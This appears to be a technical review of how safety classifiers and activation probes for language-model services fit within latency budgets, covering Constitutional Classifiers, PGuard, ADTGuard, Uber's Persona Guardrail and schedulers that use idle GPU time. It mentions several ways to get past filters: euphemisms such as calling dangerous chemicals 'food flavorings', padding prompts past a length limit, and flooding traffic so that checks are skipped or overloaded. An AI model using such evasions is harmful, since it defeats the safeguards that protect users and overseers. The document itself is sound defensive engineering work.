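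The first term covers work that is the same for every new token, the second covers relating each new token to the earlier text, and the third covers reading from memory. The constant d is a fixed overhead. Qiao and colleagues obtain the constants by timing the model on the hardware that runs it, and report errors below 4%.

The time a model takes to read new text depends heavily on how much text comes before it. An 8-billion-parameter model read 2,048 tokens in 51 ms at the start of a prompt, but took 124 ms when 40,000 tokens came before them, which is too long for a 100 ms target.

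Unlike periodic tasks, requests arrive at random. Qiao and colleagues cite a study in which the load on a language-model service tripled within a few seconds, so slack available in one step may be gone soon afterwards.

Percentile targets also permit some missed deadlines, so the scheduler can occasionally exceed the slack and still meet the target. If 1% of tokens may be late and delays are independent, a 300-token reply has a 95% chance of containing at least one late token. This tolerance makes a filter easier to schedule, but a percentile target for the filter itself would also allow some late verdicts.

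### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a separate classifier that reads a whole prompt or reply. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) puts the average time per check at roughly 200 to 600 ms when the classifier is a language model with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

A prompt check can run while the main model generates its reply. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which filters encrypted requests, a classifier on a second GPU always finished before a 200-token reply was complete. It added no delay but needed about 140 GiB of extra memory. This approach works only if the service shows none of the reply until the check finishes.

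Checking a complete reply delays the user for much longer than the check takes, because the service has to wait for the last token before it can show the first. At 24 ms per token, a 500-token reply takes 12 seconds to write.

A streaming filter avoids this wait by checking the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers later found ways around the system, such as telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

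Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, respond with a classifier that reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. This made it harder to hide harmful text but cost about 50% more than the earlier system. To cut the cost, they added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For a token with activations h, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

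$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If h contains 4,096 numbers, the probe needs about 4,096 multiplications. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion to process the same token.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. It uses a fortieth as much compute as the classifier that reads prompt and reply together, or about 4% as much as the earlier system. If that earlier system added 23.7% to the main model's compute, the new one adds about 1%. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

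Google DeepMind reports a similar saving in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe backed up by Gemini Flash, one of the company's smaller models, made better predictions than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The company now uses probes to detect attempts to use its models for cyberattacks.

A probe takes little computation, but reading its result can still slow the model. According to Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), a GPU that stops to wait at the wrong moment can delay the whole batch much longer than the probe's calculation does. PGuard runs alongside the main model's calculations and returns its scores with the text. On a 122-billion-parameter model, it added 0.82% to 2.26% to the total time.

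The table compares the three approaches. ADTGuard also reads the model's activations, but it uses a larger network than a simple probe and holds back each token until its check finishes.

| Filter | Measured cost | Verdict deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier on the whole text | About 200–600 ms per check | Before the service shows any of the reply |
| Check on every token (ADTGuard) | 2.3 ms per token | Before the service releases that token |
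| Probe inside the serving system (PGuard) | 0.82–2.26% of total time | Before the application shows the text that the score covers |

A probe that runs in every step needs no slack or server of its own, because designers count its time as part of the host task. If the step is slow, the token and its score are both late, but the application can still wait for the score before showing the token.

### A check on every token

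*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay its filter adds to an 8-billion-parameter model. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token reply, the filter raised the average time per token from 18.787 to 21.098 ms and the time for the whole request from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds.

The time to first token rose from 103.5 to 127.2 ms, about ten times the increase for later tokens. The filter can't score a token until the model has processed it, which happens in the step that generates the next one. The first token therefore waits for an extra step as well as for its check. Later tokens are also delayed by one step, but this doesn't increase the time between them.

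ADTGuard's network has about 15.6 million parameters, 0.2% as many as the model it checks, but it increased total time by 12%. Wei and colleagues ran the model and the check one after the other, without CUDA graphs, which launch many GPU operations together. Much of the delay may therefore come from waiting and from starting small operations, and better engineering could reduce it.

The tests were also run with one user at a time. In a real service, each step would produce tokens for many users, and the check would have to score them all. The measurements are averages and don't show how the check's running time grows with batch size.

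If the target is 25 ms per token and the check always adds 2.3 ms, the check fits only while generation takes 22.7 ms or less. At the measured speed, each step leaves about 6.2 ms of slack, so the check fits with about 3.9 ms to spare. If more users join and generation slows to 24 ms, each token takes 26.3 ms with the check and misses the target.

If the filter added only 2.26%, PGuard's highest overhead figure, a 24 ms step would take about 24.5 ms and meet the target. That percentage comes from a much larger model, so it may not apply here.

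### When the check does not fit

The service can let the user wait. At 26.3 ms per token, a 500-token reply takes 13.2 seconds instead of 12, and few readers would notice. But each GPU produces about 9% fewer tokens per second. If the service is already near its limit, requests start to queue and new users wait longer for their first token.

The filter can run less often if the service holds text back. Suppose the filter scores every tenth token, each score covers the whole reply so far, and the service releases ten tokens at a time. If the other nine steps need no filter work, the average falls to 24.2 ms per token. Users still see only checked text, but it arrives in bursts about 242 ms apart. This meets a 25 ms average limit but not a rule that 99% of gaps must be under 100 ms.

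*PGuard* has an option to score only every few tokens, because harmful content usually appears in phrases rather than single words. Versions that keep a running record of the reply must still update it at every token, so they save less time. Skipping those updates could make later scores wrong, as happened when the hardware monitors of Lo and colleagues dropped checks.

Skipping checks only when the system is busy is riskier, because an attacker could switch the filter off by sending extra traffic.

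The last option is to show text immediately and let the verdicts lag. This works only if the filter can keep up on average. With 1 ms of slack per step and 2.3 ms of work per token, the filter falls further behind with every token. By the end of a 500-token reply it has checked only about 216 tokens, and the user has already seen the rest.

For text that people read on a screen, waiting is usually the best choice. A target of 25 ms per token is four times as strict as Qiao and colleagues' example, so the service can relax it. But when demand exceeds capacity, the service also has to limit new requests, or the waits will keep growing.

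A filter that checks every token can still detect harm too late. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a user asked for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. The filter raised an alarm at token 105 and withheld everything from there on, but the first 104 tokens had already appeared, including four of the insults. Each of those tokens had passed its check because the evidence of harm built up gradually.

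The study's main score doesn't measure this delay, because it counts a harmful reply as detected if the alarm comes at any point before the end. On one test set, ADTGuard missed 31 of 533 harmful replies and raised false alarms on 38 of 467 safe ones (8%). That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a public chat service, so a provider would have to raise the alarm threshold and accept more misses or later alarms.

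### A filter with its own machines

Uber's *Persona Guardrail* checks each request before an AI agent acts on it and each reply before the user sees it. The application waits for both checks, so Uber allows the filter only a small, fixed fraction of the application's total response time. Uber's target of completing 90% of calls in under 100 ms comes from this limit.

The filter is a language model with about 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. It outputs a single token, either allow or block, so nearly all its computation goes to processing the input. About 93% of the input is instructions and rules that stay the same from call to call, and the system reuses its stored results for them. Without the stored results, for example after a change to the rules, a call would process about 14 times as many new tokens.

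Uber's system also rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2.1% of the total, before they reach a GPU. This stops very long inputs from delaying other checks. But the application must treat a rejected prompt as blocked, or an attacker could avoid the filter by padding a prompt past the limit.

The table shows response times on one GPU, without network delays.

| Calls per second | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
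|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57–61 ms | 77 ms |
| 30 | 57–61 ms | About 100 ms |
| 50 | 57–61 ms | 104 ms |

The filter easily meets its target, but the slowest calls take longer as traffic grows, even though the GPU is never more than 65% busy. At 30 calls a second, about one call every three seconds takes longer than 100 ms. A percentile target for single calls is also a poor guide to delays across whole conversations. If 10% of calls were slow and delays were independent, about 19% of exchanges with two calls would have at least one slow call.

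A faster model would not necessarily be better. In Uber's comparison, the fastest model had a median time of 81 ms and the chosen model 95 ms. But the fastest model approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved at least 99%.

Running the filter on separate machines protects it in much the same way as a scheduling server's budget does. But every new request needs checks, so the filter's queue still grows with traffic. Uber can add GPUs for the filter independently of the main model, and needs enough to handle the busiest periods.

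### Using the gaps in interactive serving

Providers buy enough GPUs for peak traffic, so many GPUs are idle at other times. In one test by Qiao and colleagues, a GPU at average load had more than 70% of its capacity unused. Several systems use this spare capacity for deferrable work, such as summarising documents for customers who accept a 24-hour wait.

ConServe adds deferrable tokens to a step as long as its formula predicts that interactive users will still get their tokens on time. It can also interrupt deferrable work, since a large batch could otherwise delay a new user by 970 ms. To do this, it checks for urgent requests after every four layers of the model. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model, it could react within 13 ms.

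*HyGen* (Sun, Wang and Lai, 2025) uses a similar method. Its scheduler places interactive requests first, subtracts their predicted time from the step's time budget, and fills what remains with deferrable requests. The budget is set by testing different values and choosing the largest that still meets the targets. Predicted step times were off by less than 2% on average.

Like slack stealing, both methods allow extra work to delay the host up to its deadline. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to background service. It pauses deferrable work in less than 1 ms when an interactive request arrives. It resumes that work only after interactive work has been absent for twice the longest normal gap between steps, so deferrable work doesn't restart between two tokens of a reply. Tencent runs Valve on 8,054 GPUs and estimates that it saves 2,170.

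| System | When deferrable work runs | Effect on interactive users |
|---|---|---|
| ConServe | In the same steps as interactive work | 99th-percentile times for first and later tokens within 25% and 19%, on average, of those without deferrable work |
| HyGen | In the same steps as interactive work | Delays within a chosen limit, such as 5% |
| Valve | Only when no interactive request is active | Time to first token up by less than 5%, time per token by less than 2% |

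ConServe returns more late results when the latency target leaves no slack. Qiao and colleagues set the target at the 99th-percentile latency measured without deferrable work, so about 1% of results would normally be late. With deferrable work, 14% were late in the worst setting. When they relaxed the target, fewer than 1% were late.

### Why a filter cannot wait for a quiet moment

These systems could run a filter as deferrable work, but its verdicts would arrive late. Valve is the clearest case because it would pause the filter while the model was writing the reply. If the service showed text immediately, the user would have read it all before the check began. If the service held the reply until the verdict, the user would have to wait until the GPU had no interactive requests to serve.

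On a busy GPU, that moment may never come. Suppose requests arrive at random and each takes 12 seconds. If one arrives every six seconds on average, the GPU has no active request about 14% of the time. If two arrive every second, it is practically never without one.

ConServe and HyGen could run the filter alongside interactive work, but they would give it less time as traffic grew. That suits work such as summaries, which can wait until the evening, but every new reply adds to the checking needed. The table assumes that checking a reply takes a tenth as much computing as writing it.

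| Capacity used for replies | Capacity left | Capacity needed for checks | Replies checked on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 68% | 3.2% | All |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | All |
| 96% | 4% | 9.6% | 42% |

If traffic triples from 32% to 96% of capacity within seconds, the filter goes from having far more time than it needs to missing more than half of the replies. Adding machines takes too long to help. Sun and colleagues say that scaling within minutes is often impractical.

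A blocking filter also needs at least the same priority as the reply it checks. The reply can't appear until the check is finished, so the user waits for whatever the scheduler puts ahead of the filter. Giving the filter low priority therefore defeats the purpose of giving the user's request high priority.

A filter on the same GPU can also slow the main model, even if the main model has priority. In the test by Zhao and Georgantas, an image classifier took more than 3.6 times as long as usual when it ran beside a language model, but only 1.8 times as long beside a small object detector. This suggests that a smaller filter would slow the main model less.

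Deferrable capacity is useful for checks with distant deadlines. During quiet hours, a provider could use a larger model to re-examine stored conversations, find patterns of abuse across many requests and close the accounts responsible. These checks come too late to stop the first harmful reply but can prevent later ones.

To check text before it appears, a provider could run a probe in every step and reserve separate machines for a second classifier. The provider would have to decide how many suspicious replies those machines should be able to handle. In a two-stage version that Cunningham and colleagues tested before adding probes, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two stages together use an average of about 0.43 units. If an attacker made every exchange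 look suspicious, the average would rise to about 1.33 units, roughly three times as much.

A provider that reserved only enough machines for the average load would need a rule for when the load was higher. It could hold suspicious replies until the second classifier had time to check them, and let the others continue. An attacker could then delay some innocent users whose replies looked suspicious, but could not get a suspicious reply released without a second check.
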